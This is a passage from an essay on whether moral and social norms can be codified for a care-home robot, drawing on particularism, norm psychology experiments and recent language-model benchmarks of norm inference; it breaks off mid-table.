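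Silencing differs from what a robot does when it compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed change. But silencing describes only someone who sees clearly that Arthur is hurt. If Ruth is unsure whether he is hurt or only tired, she has to consider which mistake would be worse, however kind she is.

### The same feature on both sides

Jonathan Dancy gives a more specific reason for distrusting written norms. In *Ethics Without Principles*, he defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way.

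Vaccarino Bremner quotes a chain of cases from Dancy, which runs roughly as follows:

- Causing someone pain is wrong.
- Causing pain as a legal punishment for an offence is not wrong.
- Causing pain as a legal punishment is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person.

The verdict changes twice, but that doesn't establish holism, because pain might count against an action every time and sometimes be outweighed. Dancy needs cases in which the same feature counts against an action in one situation and in favour of it in another.

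In the card game, the same consideration can count for one joke and against another. Joan's long friendship with Arthur counts in favour of her first joke, because he knows that she likes him and takes the insult as affection. It counts against the second, because a remark about his wife hurts more from an old friend who ought to have known better. The prospect of a laugh also counts for the first joke and against the second, since Joan made the first to get the whole table laughing, but the table's laughter would have been the cruellest part of the second.

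This is a problem for a robot in which single features activate norms, one of the options that Malle and colleagues describe. If "old friends" activates a permission to tease, the robot will tease after both remarks. If it has learned from experience that teasing sometimes delights old friends and sometimes hurts them, it may settle on an intermediate value that is wrong for both remarks.

The designers could make the norm depend on both the relationship and the topic, so that old friends may tease each other about mistakes at cards but not about illness. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. This norm would need one if Arthur started joking about his own bad memory, because a friend who then refused to laugh would make him feel like a patient.

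In 3:AM Magazine's *ethics without principles*, Dancy replies to the proposal to keep adding conditions that the process might never end, and that an added condition may not be a reason but an "enabler", which allows another feature to be a reason. For example, the fact that Arthur isn't grieving is no reason to tease him, but it allows a joke's wit to count in the joke's favour. The distinction matters to a theory of reasons, but a robot could treat enablers and reasons alike and still behave correctly, so the more serious objection for a designer is that the list might never end.

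Holism also makes unnoticed changes in context more worrying. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* raises the sceptical thought that a consideration which justified an action may no longer do so, because the context has changed without one's noticing. It compares constantly worrying about this to saving every sales receipt. A player who kept checking whether her friendship with Arthur still counted in favour of teasing him would be poor company, so she has to rely on noticing the change without looking for it.

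### Relevance and the frame problem

Holism would pose less of a problem if an agent could tell which facts might change a reason's direction. The frame problem suggests that this is hard to do by following rules. In artificial intelligence, the term originally referred to the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, but philosophers often use it for the broader problem of how an agent finds what is relevant among everything it knows.

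Suppose the robot has stored 1,000 facts about the residents and must work out which bear on its next joke. It could check them one by one, but some matter only in combination. A nurse's lunchtime call to the hospital, for example, is relevant only if she was asking about Arthur's wife. There are 499,500 pairs of facts and more than 166 million groups of three. A rule to ignore irrelevant combinations would help only if the robot could identify them without examining them.

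Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the frame problem to ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). They criticise the idea that thinking consists of manipulating representations by rules that a programmer could write down. Attempts to model thinking this way have persistently struggled to determine what is relevant, which people do well enough in daily life. They argue that this supports the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality and that people don't need such a system to master it.

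The second claim is better supported than the first. If people find relevant facts without following stated principles, they can probably find morally relevant facts that way too, but it doesn't follow that no principle is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which people use to decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market but is almost useless to someone choosing shares. Morality could likewise have an exceptionless standard that nobody could use to decide what to do during a card game.

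The argument is also weaker against machines in general than against machines that run on stated principles. A pattern-completion system runs on a program, but its programmers haven't written down which facts matter to a joke, so we have to test whether it finds the right ones.

### What defenders of principles reply

Generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, can accept much of this. Many hedge their principles, as in "other things equal, lying is wrong". W. D. Ross thought that duties such as gratitude always carry some weight but can give way to more important ones. A principle can also set a default, such as that teasing between friends is fine unless something makes it wrong. Dancy himself allows default reasons, which count in their usual direction unless the context interferes. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge examine the idea from the generalist side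 in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007).

Under the rule "teasing is fine unless something is wrong", the robot can tease people whenever it notices nothing unusual, which covers most of the afternoon. It doesn't have to prove before each joke that nobody is ill, bereaved or in a bad mood. But it must be able to recognise a reason not to tease that nobody has listed, and the rule contains no instructions for doing this.

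Another reply is that some reasons always count in favour of an action, or always count against it. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Roger Crisp objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. The wit of a remark, for example, may matter only because people enjoy it. Crisp suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action, and the same may be true of hurting Arthur. A friend may be right to tell him an unwelcome truth, but the pain it causes him still counts against telling him.

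If Crisp is right, the robot could have a stable norm, provided that the norm refers to hurt and not to friendship, cards or laughter. But the robot would still have to infer hurt from cues such as laughter, and the significance of those cues changes with the situation.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* notes that it is also easier to predict what follows from generalist principles than from particularist reasons, and residents have an interest in knowing what a robot will do. Berker (2007) raises a deeper objection to particularism. Particularists deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a situation combine into a duty. Berker argues that both denials together leave them with no coherent notion of a reason. If he is right, particularists must give up one of the denials, but that wouldn't by itself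 produce a list of norms for the card table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Richard Holton's "principled particularism" as a middle position, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all. Ruth could then be acting on a good principle when she speaks up, and the designers' list, which has to be finite, could still lack it.

### The spirit of a norm

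Arnold and Scheutz (2023, *AI Magazine*) want robots to understand what their explicit norms are for. They define the "spirit" of a norm as the often unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change, including what is most important to uphold. For example, two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into a primary school. But if they are repairing the building during the summer holidays, perhaps they may carry on, because the norm is meant to protect children and none are there. The same norm becomes relevant in a rowdy bar, where it usually isn't, if a bartender briefly has to bring her child in.

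At the card table, Arthur has told the robot to leave his wife out of it. Suppose a nurse then asks the robot to tell him that his wife has telephoned. A robot that took his request literally would not pass on the message. Arthur wanted the jokes to stop, and he would be furious to learn that the robot had kept the message from him.

Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot learn in four steps:

1. which situations belong to which normative contexts;
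2. which norms apply in each context;
3. which consistent set of those norms to follow when they conflict with each other or with more general ones, such as "don't lie";
4. which permitted actions best achieve its goals.

Arnold and Scheutz illustrate this with asking for directions. People do it in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the telephone, so no physical feature is common to every case. They therefore treat a normative context as a "cluster concept", whose instances overlap without all sharing a defining property. The robot would start with a detailed description of the first case it met and drop details as it met others, until the description contained only one person who wants to know the way and another who may be able to tell them.

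Under the accompanying norm, someone who knows the way ought to give directions, provided the context is normal. Exceptions include a stranger asking where the person's partner works and a robber asking for the way out of a shopping centre.

This is a compromise between classification and judgement. The robot still sorts situations into contexts and can state its norms. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, from Scheutz's laboratory, stresses that an agent with explicit norms can point to them when it justifies its actions. But deciding what counts as "normal" involves most of what Herman and McDowell were concerned with. To know that the robber's question isn't a normal request for directions, the robot has to notice that he is a robber and that this matters. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that engineers know how to solve only the fourth step,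 and describe the other three as open research challenges.

### Recognition without a written rule

People can recognise things without a written rule. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Software trained on examples can recognise faces too, although no programmer has specified what distinguishes each one. If kindness can't be codified, nobody can give the robot a complete set of instructions for it, but the robot might still learn to respond as a kind person would.

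A person's moral responses can be better than the principles they profess. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although his upbringing has convinced him it is wrong. It also cites Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who treat exemplary moral conduct as something like a skill. On such accounts, a person can respond to the right features of a situation without representing them as reasons.

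McDowell is struck that a pupil can go on to new cases after a teacher has shown them what to do in a few and talked a little about why. He thinks this is possible because the pupil already shares a great deal with the teacher, including human nature. A robot doesn't share that nature, and would have to make up for this with far more examples or with what it has learned from human writing. McDowell's argument doesn't settle whether that would be enough. He also allows that judgement can take effort, and that a skilful description may change how someone sees a case. The robot could therefore learn from what the nurses say about a case as well as from their verdicts.

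Even very good judgement would leave the robot ignorant of some norms. A perceptive visitor might see at once that Joan had hurt Arthur, but wouldn't know that the chair by the window was his. The designers could write that norm down in a sentence. To teach the robot about hurt, they might show it recordings of many games and ask experienced nurses when the teasing should have stopped. Where the nurses agreed, the designers could check the robot's answers against the nurses' on games it had never seen, without anyone stating a rule. The memorial game would be a harder test, because the nurses would probably disagree, with some wanting the jokes to stop and others laughing at them.

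## Do contexts have boundaries before people act in them?

If experienced nurses disagreed about joking at the memorial game, some of them might be wrong. Or perhaps nothing about the afternoon had settled whether jokes were welcome until Arthur and his friends began making them. This is the first question on which the four positions differ. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have gathered a lot of evidence on it, often while studying something else.

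If contexts have boundaries in advance, people who have never met should name much the same norms for a given place and role, and different norms for other places, without watching anyone interact. If agents infer contexts from cues, the same should be true, but changing a cue should also change which norms people apply. If participants settle the context between them, strangers should agree on less, and what people say and do to each other should be able to change the norms even when the place, the people and the stakes stay the same.

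Someone who puts judgement first might expect people to agree that Joan's second remark was wrong even if they disagreed about what kind of occasion the afternoon had become. The studies below didn't test for that pattern, so they are mainly relevant to the other three positions.

### What strangers agree on

The most direct evidence that contexts have settled boundaries comes from people who have had no chance to negotiate them. In their first picture experiment, Malle and colleagues analysed answers from 119 people recruited online. Each person saw four scenes and had a minute per scene to type its norms. Some people wrote what they were supposed to do there, others what they were allowed to do, and others what they were not allowed to do. They typed about six norms per scene, and two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

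In this experiment, 87.5% of prescriptions belonged to a single scene, compared with 95% in the initial research that Malle and colleagues reported in 2019. Of the ten prohibitions that people named most often for each scene, only 48.8% belonged to a single scene. People also named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed less about them. On average, 27% of people named any given top-ten prohibition, compared with 37% for a prescription. This difference matters for the card game, where the players know what they are supposed to do and the doubt is about what they must not say.

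Agreement falls quickly after the most obvious norms. In the 2019 paper, 94% of people named the leading norm for a scene, but only 21% named the eighth. The others may just not have thought of the eighth norm, rather than rejecting it. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation. Of the people who listed what is allowed in a library, 84% mentioned reading and only 32% mentioned using the computers. When the researchers showed other people the seven most common answers and asked whether each was allowed, 99% of the replies were yes.

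The same experiment suggests that some places have sharper boundaries than others. When people judged actions that had been listed as allowed in other scenes, they accepted 43% of them for the library and 75% for the jogging path. A care home's common room is probably more like the jogging path, since residents do many different things there.

These results favour the prediction that people arrive with many norms already attached to particular places. But the experiments involved no interaction, and the scenes were easy to tell apart. They therefore cannot show how many of these norms would still hold once people began to interact, or whether people would agree as well about contexts that are harder to distinguish, such as two similar card games.

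Surveys of this kind may also pick up people's private opinions along with the norms they share. To address this, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, described a situation, asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid a bonus to anyone whose rating matched the most common one in the group. To win the bonus, participants had to guess the shared view, even if they thought it was mistaken. They couldn't confer, so they could match each other reliably only by drawing on something they already had in common.

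Krupka and Weber applied the method to the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In one version, the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In another, each starts with $5, and the dictator may give money away or take the stranger's. Both versions allow the same final divisions. Yet raters judged it worse to leave the stranger with nothing when the dictator had to take the $5 to do it, and dictators in that version left the stranger with more money on average.

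The line between failing to give and taking therefore existed before anyone played, and people who had never met could identify it. This is stronger evidence than a list of library rules because the two situations differ so little. But paying raters for matching answers rewards any answer they expect others to give. If everyone assumes that care home residents are easily offended, raters could all win the bonus by calling a joke inappropriate even if no resident would object to it. The dictator and the stranger also never speak, so they have no chance to change what is appropriate between them.

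### Whether a place prompts its norms

People might agree about a library's norms when a researcher asks, yet not act on them until somebody hushes them. In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis tested whether thinking of a place is enough to trigger its norms. In their first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards, a second saw the same library but had been told only to study the picture, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to go there. All of them then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters on a screen were real words.

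Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "silent" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average. Students who studied the library picture without expecting to visit took 568 milliseconds, and those who expected to visit the station took 578. The groups did not differ reliably on words unrelated to silence.

In the second experiment, 69 students read ten words aloud into a microphone after the same preparation. Those who expected to go to the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.6 for those who had only studied the library picture and 84.5 for the station group. A third experiment used an expensive restaurant, and hidden cameras recorded how often students cleared biscuit crumbs from the table. Aarts and Dijksterhuis conclude from the series that a place affects behaviour when people mean to go there and already strongly associate it with a certain behaviour.

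The experiment is evidence that people associate places with ways of behaving, but much weaker evidence that they know where one context ends and the next begins. The norm took effect without anyone else's help, which seems to fit the view that contexts have settled boundaries. But the students who lowered their voices were sitting in a laboratory cubicle, where nobody required them to be quiet, and were following the norm of a place they had not yet entered. The picture also had no detectable effect on students who weren't planning a visit, which suggests that the physical features of a place matter less than what a person is about to do there.

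The effect is uncertain. It amounts to less than 1.5 decibels in groups of about 23 people, whereas the men in the study spoke 3.2 decibels louder than the women. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, ran two further experiments on whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but two of the three researchers had also run the original study. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008), in *Silence and Table Manners*, reported that people find a place's norms more relevant when they expect to go there. It would be unwise to rely on this finding, because Stapel's university later dismissed him for faking data in other research (Akst, *Stapel Paper Retracted*).

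Dijksterhuis had earlier reported that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia questions than thinking about football hooligans. When many laboratories repeated that study together, the *Registered Replication Report* (2018) found a difference of only 0.14%. This doesn't refute the library experiments, because trivia scores have nothing to do with norms or places. But both lines of work assume that bringing an idea to mind changes behaviour without people noticing, so the library result needs a test on a similar scale before we can rely on it much.

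Reaction times from the picture experiments give better evidence about what a scene brings to mind. Malle and colleagues had usable data from 322 people, who judged one action after another for each scene. Participants took 1,087 milliseconds on average to agree that they were supposed to do something typical of the scene, and 1,330 milliseconds to agree to the same about an action borrowed from another scene. They were slower to accept typical prohibitions (1,522 milliseconds) than borrowed ones (1,374 milliseconds), but Malle and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a fluke because participants in a replication in progress were equally slow to accept both.

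Their explanation is that a scene quickly brings to mind what people are supposed to do, while most prohibitions come to mind only when somebody considers the forbidden action. It would be a waste of effort to enter every room thinking of everything one mustn't do there. A newcomer to the card table would know immediately to wait her turn, but people may not consider whether jokes about Arthur's marriage are acceptable until Joan makes one.

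A prohibition can apply before anyone thinks of it. The norm against murder applies on a beach, even though nobody walks there thinking about it. The reaction times do undermine the idea that people have a complete list of a context's norms in mind when they enter it. If a designer asked residents to write that list, they would probably leave out many of the prohibitions, including some they would all endorse when asked.

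### One game under two names

In the studies so far, people judged situations that differed in place or ownership. A better test of whether place and ownership fix the context is to hold them constant and vary something else. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) did this in *The Name of the Game*, using students who played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

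The researchers told some pairs of students that they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and others that they were playing the "Community Game", though the rules and payments were identical. In the first round, about a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. Advisers in the students' dormitories had nominated people they thought especially likely to cooperate or to refuse, but the nominations did not predict who cooperated. The name also had a large effect in a similar experiment with Israeli pilots.

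The result is evidence against the idea that the place, players and payments determine what people will treat as appropriate. It is weaker evidence for negotiation than it may seem, because the players didn't choose the game's name. An experimenter announced it, and each player had to work out alone what it implied. Someone who believes that people infer contexts from cues would call the name a powerful cue, since the players had little else to go on.

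Researchers disagree about what the cue changed. The word "community" may have made people want to cooperate, or think that they ought to. Or it may only have made them expect the other player to cooperate, in which case their preferences could have been the same under both names. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). They first reproduced the basic effect, with "Stock Market Game" in place of "Wall Street Game". Then they changed the game so that only one of the players controlled her own choice. If the name affected what people wanted, it should still have influenced that player, but the difference between the names disappeared.

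The effect of the name also vanished when the players moved one after the other. The second player then knew what the first had done and no longer needed the name to guess. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the names work as coordination devices. A player who hears "Community Game" expects the other to cooperate and is willing to do the same. Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt (2011) report a compatible result in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, where different descriptions of a game about contributing to a common fund changed both what people gave and what they expected others to give.

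These experiments mostly measured choices and expectations, so they don't directly show whether the names affected norms. Cooperation is a norm only if people demand it of each other, and a player who refuses to cooperate in the Wall Street Game might still think that everyone ought to. But many norms are conditional in practice. People feel bound to queue only where others are queueing, so a name that changes what players expect of others can also change whether they think the norm applies. Researchers could check this with Krupka and Weber's method, by paying people for matching others' ratings of how inappropriate it is to refuse to cooperate under each name.

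The explanation in terms of beliefs partly supports both positions. Expecting cooperation is reasonable only if the other player reads the name the same way, so in that sense the players make it a cooperative game between them. But they read it the same way because they already share ideas about communities and stock markets. If Joan says "It's only a bit of fun" before the cards come out, she is relying on similar shared ideas. Arthur could then ask her what she meant by fun, but the players in the experiments had no opportunity to discuss or reject the name, so the experiments don't show what would happen if he did.

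### Boundaries that people draw and keep up

In a pretend game, people make the norms themselves. Emily Wyman, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2009) used this in *Normativity and Context in Young Children's Pretend Play*, a pair of studies with three-year-olds. In the first, the children played a game in which an object stood for something else. They protested when another character joined the game and then used the object for its ordinary purpose, but not when she did the same thing without having joined.

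In the second study, one object had different pretend identities in two games. For example, a stick might be a toothbrush in one and a spoon in the other. The children objected when the character treated the object as if it had its identity from the other game, but accepted the same action in the game where it belonged. So the children were enforcing a norm that depended on which game was under way.

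This is the clearest evidence here that a context can depend on participants. Nothing about a stick makes it right or wrong to brush one's teeth with it, and studying the stick beforehand would not reveal which identity it would have in a game. The boundary exists because people started a game, and it applies only to those who join. Once the game had begun, though, the children treated the boundary as a fact that a newcomer could get wrong. Because they had learned both games from adults who kept the two separate, the studies show that three-year-olds can recognise and defend a boundary someone else has made, but not how well they could draw one themselves.

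Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, studied boundaries by having people violate them. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking his students to behave like lodgers in their own homes for between fifteen minutes and an hour, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students refused or did not succeed. In about four fifths of the cases, the families were astonished and demanded explanations. Many supplied their own, such as that the student was ill, was overworked or had quarrelled with a fiancée.

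The families' quick and often angry reactions suggest that they already had firm expectations of dinner. If they had been deciding afresh each evening what kind of occasion it was, they might have treated the politeness as a proposal and gone along with it. But what the families did next fits the view that participants keep a context going. By deciding that a daughter was overworked, her parents could go on treating the evening as an ordinary family dinner at which one person was tired.

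In a related demonstration, the experimenter played noughts and crosses, let the other person move first, then moved that person's mark to a different square and took a turn as though nothing odd had happened. Garfinkel reported that most people objected or asked for an explanation. Those who decided they were playing a new game were less disturbed than those who kept trying to make sense of the move under the old rules. So when something goes badly wrong, people may revise their idea of the occasion instead of condemning the act, and the same act can lead different people to different conclusions about what the occasion is.

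Garfinkel called these exercises demonstrations, not experiments. They had no comparison groups, and in the lodger exercise the students reported on their own families, sometimes while embarrassed or amused. Surprise is also a poor measure of a norm, because parents might be surprised by a son who asks permission to open the fridge merely because he has never asked before. Their anger is better evidence, since it suggests that they thought he owed them different behaviour.

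All these designs either stop before people interact or disrupt the interaction on purpose. Di Rienzo and colleagues instead watched people keep an ordinary occasion going. One of them spent three weeks in a behavioural science laboratory in Western Europe, filming and taking notes while three researchers trained three volunteers to use a simulated prosthetic hand. The volunteers wore a virtual reality headset and controlled the hand with the muscles of their forearm, in a game about making drinks in a coffee shop. The laboratory was a behaviour setting in Barker's sense, and within it the observers identified four places of action, each with its own norms:

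- a table behind a screen, for coats, bags and labelled equipment, where people kept things tidy;
- an open area where the researchers fitted and calibrated the equipment, taking care over accuracy and the volunteer's safety;
- a playing field marked with blue tape, where the volunteer moved freely and everyone else stayed out;
- the positions just outside it, from which the researchers watched the volunteer and noted errors.

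Calibration and the game took place on the same patch of floor at different times. The researchers walked about on it freely during calibration but stayed behind the tape once the game began, so a robot's location alone would not have been enough to determine whether it could cross. People also had to maintain the boundary during the game. One researcher who wanted a photograph almost tiptoed round the edge, and on his way back turned sideways to squeeze between a desk and the taped area, even though the volunteer couldn't see him and nothing physical blocked the shorter route.

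Yet people crossed the tape when the experiment required it. Just before one volunteer started a level, a researcher noticed that she had drifted away from the centre. His colleague walked straight onto the field, asked her to wait, guided her back by the shoulders and left. If the norm had been "never enter during a session", he would have broken it. Everyone present seems to have understood that the tape was there to protect the volunteer and the data, and that briefly stepping over it served the same purpose.

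In the most revealing episode, which nobody had foreseen, a researcher noticed during a game that he couldn't hear any sound. The volunteer said it was quiet but audible, and declined the other researcher's offer to turn it up. Then she asked whether it should be louder for their research. The first researcher decided that it should, because the sound gave players information, and his colleague crossed the tape to turn it up. Di Rienzo and colleagues think the researchers would probably know what to do the next time.

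This could be a small case of negotiation, since the three at first disagreed about whether the sound mattered and a short conversation produced a rule. It could also be a case of discovery, because if quiet sound made the training sessions less comparable, it was already a problem and the researcher only had to notice it. The volunteer's question suggests that she thought the answer depended on what the research needed rather than on her own preference. On either reading, they were working out one detail of an occasion whose purpose nobody questioned.

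Di Rienzo and colleagues conclude that people perform norms as they go, and that norms are not formed beforehand. Their observations support the first claim better than the second. The researchers laid out the playing field anew for each volunteer and moved carefully to keep it intact, but they followed an experimental design that existed before the volunteer arrived. Similarly, a lesson happens only if the teacher and pupils take part, yet a timetable can announce it a week earlier.

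The observers also searched their recordings for moments when people showed sensitivity to norms, so it is unsurprising that they found norms shaping almost all activity. They had no second laboratory with different participants for comparison. They acknowledge that three weeks in one setting was too short to see how people acquire such skills, and that relationships between the participants may have mattered. According to the University of Antwerp, Di Rienzo has since studied a maker space too. Stable boundaries should be easier to find in a laboratory with a written procedure than in a workshop where people bring their own projects and have to settle more of them as they work.

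### Measuring agreement as an occasion changes

The picture studies measure agreement before anyone acts, but the laboratory observation only describes how people act and doesn't measure what they agree on. To find out whether a boundary existed before people acted, researchers would have to measure agreement about the same norms before, during and after an encounter whose character changes.

They could do this with Krupka and Weber's ratings. Suppose a large number of people rate how appropriate it would be to joke about a player's sick wife, on a scale with four options. A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two people picked at random give the same rating:

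A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of people who choose each option. A would be 1 if everyone chose the same option and 0.25 if people split evenly among the four. The researchers could film actors playing the card game until Ruth says "That's not funny", and give the film two endings. In one, Joan apologises, and in the other, Arthur laughs and picks up his cards. The following invented results would favour the view that participants settle the matter.

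| Rating of the next such joke | Before the game | After the apology | After Arthur laughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Somewhat appropriate | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Very appropriate | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Agreement (A) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

People agree very little at first, and each ending brings them closer to agreement, but on a different answer. If the boundary had existed from the start, the first column should show high agreement, and the ratings should be much the same after both endings. People would then say that Arthur had put up with a joke that was still out of bounds.

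The table may not support this reading, because Arthur's laugh might reveal that he had never minded such jokes. In that case, the raters learned about a boundary that was already there. To test whether players can create a boundary rather than discover one, the researchers could have real players draw a card to settle whether teasing each other about bad play is allowed for the next half hour. Because the draw is random, it would carry no information about anyone's feelings. If players who drew "no teasing" then rebuked each other for teasing, while those who drew "teasing" did not, they would have created the norm by agreeing to be bound by the draw, much as children do when they agree to pretend that a stick is a spoon.

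The players should give their own ratings too, since outsiders watching a film may miss what old friends take for granted. But asking them in the middle of a hand whether a joke was appropriate could spoil the game and so change what the researchers want to measure. The researchers could instead question different groups of players at different moments, so that nobody has to stop more than once. They also shouldn't hurt anyone like Arthur, so they could study a milder change, such as a practice quiz that becomes a contest when somebody offers a prize.

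Researchers could test the view that judgement comes first by also asking everyone what kind of occasion it was at each point. Raters might agree closely that another joke would be wrong but describe the afternoon in many different ways, such as a quarrel, a misunderstanding or an ordinary game with one bad moment. That would be hard to explain if people had to classify the occasion before looking up its norms.

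## What a robot would need to notice that the norms have changed

People who rate a film of the card game can take their time, and nobody at the table hears their answers. A robot that is dealing has to form a view while the hand goes on, and then act on it. To cope with Joan's second remark, it would need to:

1. treat its view of the present occasion as a guess that it may have to give up;
2. watch for events that often signal a change, such as an arrival, a new role, an announcement, a rebuke or an apology;
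3. read people's reactions to what it has just done itself;
4. allow that the occasion may match nothing in its repertoire;
5. change an action already under way without breaking earlier promises;
6. stop or ask when it is unsure.

Even if a designer had specified every context in advance, the robot would still need most of the things on this list, because it would have to know when to switch from one context to another. Researchers have recently tested language models on parts of the list, mostly in simulations. Driverless cars provide evidence from public streets, where the rules that apply to a car can change while it is moving.

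### A guess that stays open

The robot can reasonably start by assuming that this is a friendly game. It might store that guess as a probability, as a Bayesian filter does, or as a written description. Either way, evidence that arrives late in the afternoon must still be able to change the guess.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well language models revise such guesses. The model plays a newcomer on a grid laid out as a café, a shop or another public place, with an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone present. It might forbid one of the exits or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot already know them. At each step, the model records its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. After 200 steps, the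 researchers freeze this belief and give the model new errands.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests on a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then barely changed, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving the red X. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents had to stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none of them got a red X. The model gave up the belief only when it received a red X itself. A robot that had settled on "friendly card game" in the same way might not reconsider even if players repeatedly broke the norms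 it expected and nobody objected.

The set-up may partly explain this. The models had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else, so they could no longer see most of the conduct that nobody had punished. The hidden norm also never changed, so the models were correcting a belief that had been wrong from the start, whereas the robot at the card table has to abandon one that was right until a minute ago. Li and colleagues leave changing norms to future work.

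### Events that signal a change

Some kinds of event deserve attention because they so often change what people may do.

| Event | At the card table | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Arthur's daughter sits down beside him | whether the others may joke about her mother |
| Change of role | a nurse brings Arthur his tablets, so he is now a patient as well as a player | what the others may say about his health |
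| Declaration | Ruth announces the last hand | whether anyone may start a new game |
| Sanction | Ruth says "That's not funny" | whether jokes about his wife may continue |
| Repair | Joan says "Sorry, Arthur, I only meant the cards" | whether gentler teasing may resume |

A camera can detect that someone has sat down, but the robot also has to work out that she is Arthur's daughter and that this matters to the jokes. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, found that current models are poor at picking out which visible facts matter. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model could reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm that nobody had mentioned. For example, it might have to cross a road with a crossing a little way off. Three models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%.

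Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of help for one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, while a written description of the relevant objects and people, without any norms, raised it to 67.1%. The model could evidently apply many norms without being given them, which fits Herman's view that people need to learn where to look before a rule is useful to them. But whoever wrote the descriptions chose which facts to include, and so did much of the noticing for the model. The researchers also didn't check separately whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Each scene was a single view in which nothing changed, and the models were older than the best ones now available.

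Sanctions against other people are especially useful to the robot at the card table because it can learn from them without offending anyone, but models make poor use of them. In the grid simulation, the models' beliefs improved most after receiving a red X themselves, less after somebody else received one, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. Most of the human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. If the robot learns as these models do, it will learn less from Ruth's rebuke to Joan than from a rebuke for its own joke, and by the time it is rebuked itself, it will have hurt Arthur a second time.

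Training has so far done little to correct this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Its success on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but seeing how others behaved still hardly affected its beliefs. More encouragingly, when the researchers gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the larger models, never mistook it for the norm, though the distraction lowered its score from perfect on two of eight norms. The model might therefore avoid treating Arthur's preference for the window seat as a rule merely because he always sits there.

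### Stated rules and unstated changes

Declarations should be the easiest events for a machine to use, since somebody says what the rule is. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this along with many other social skills by having models control a simulated household robot. The models receive still pictures of the surroundings and the residents' words as text, and choose commands such as speaking, knocking on a door, fetching an object or stopping.

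The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in six editions, each covering one simulated week. Three editions, with 150 episodes each, follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three have 100 each and focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on norms specific to one family, who are celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. Another 210 unscored episodes provide background. Wherever possible, the researchers scored an episode from the simulator's log, for example by checking who held a cup at the end. A language model judged the rest, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on about 90% of a sample of items.

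OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results. The table gives the percentage of episodes each one passed, with the three ordinary households averaged.

| Model | Ordinary households | Several people | Safety | Family's own norms | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 77 | 78 | 85 | 83.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84 | 71 | 79 | 87 | 82.0 |
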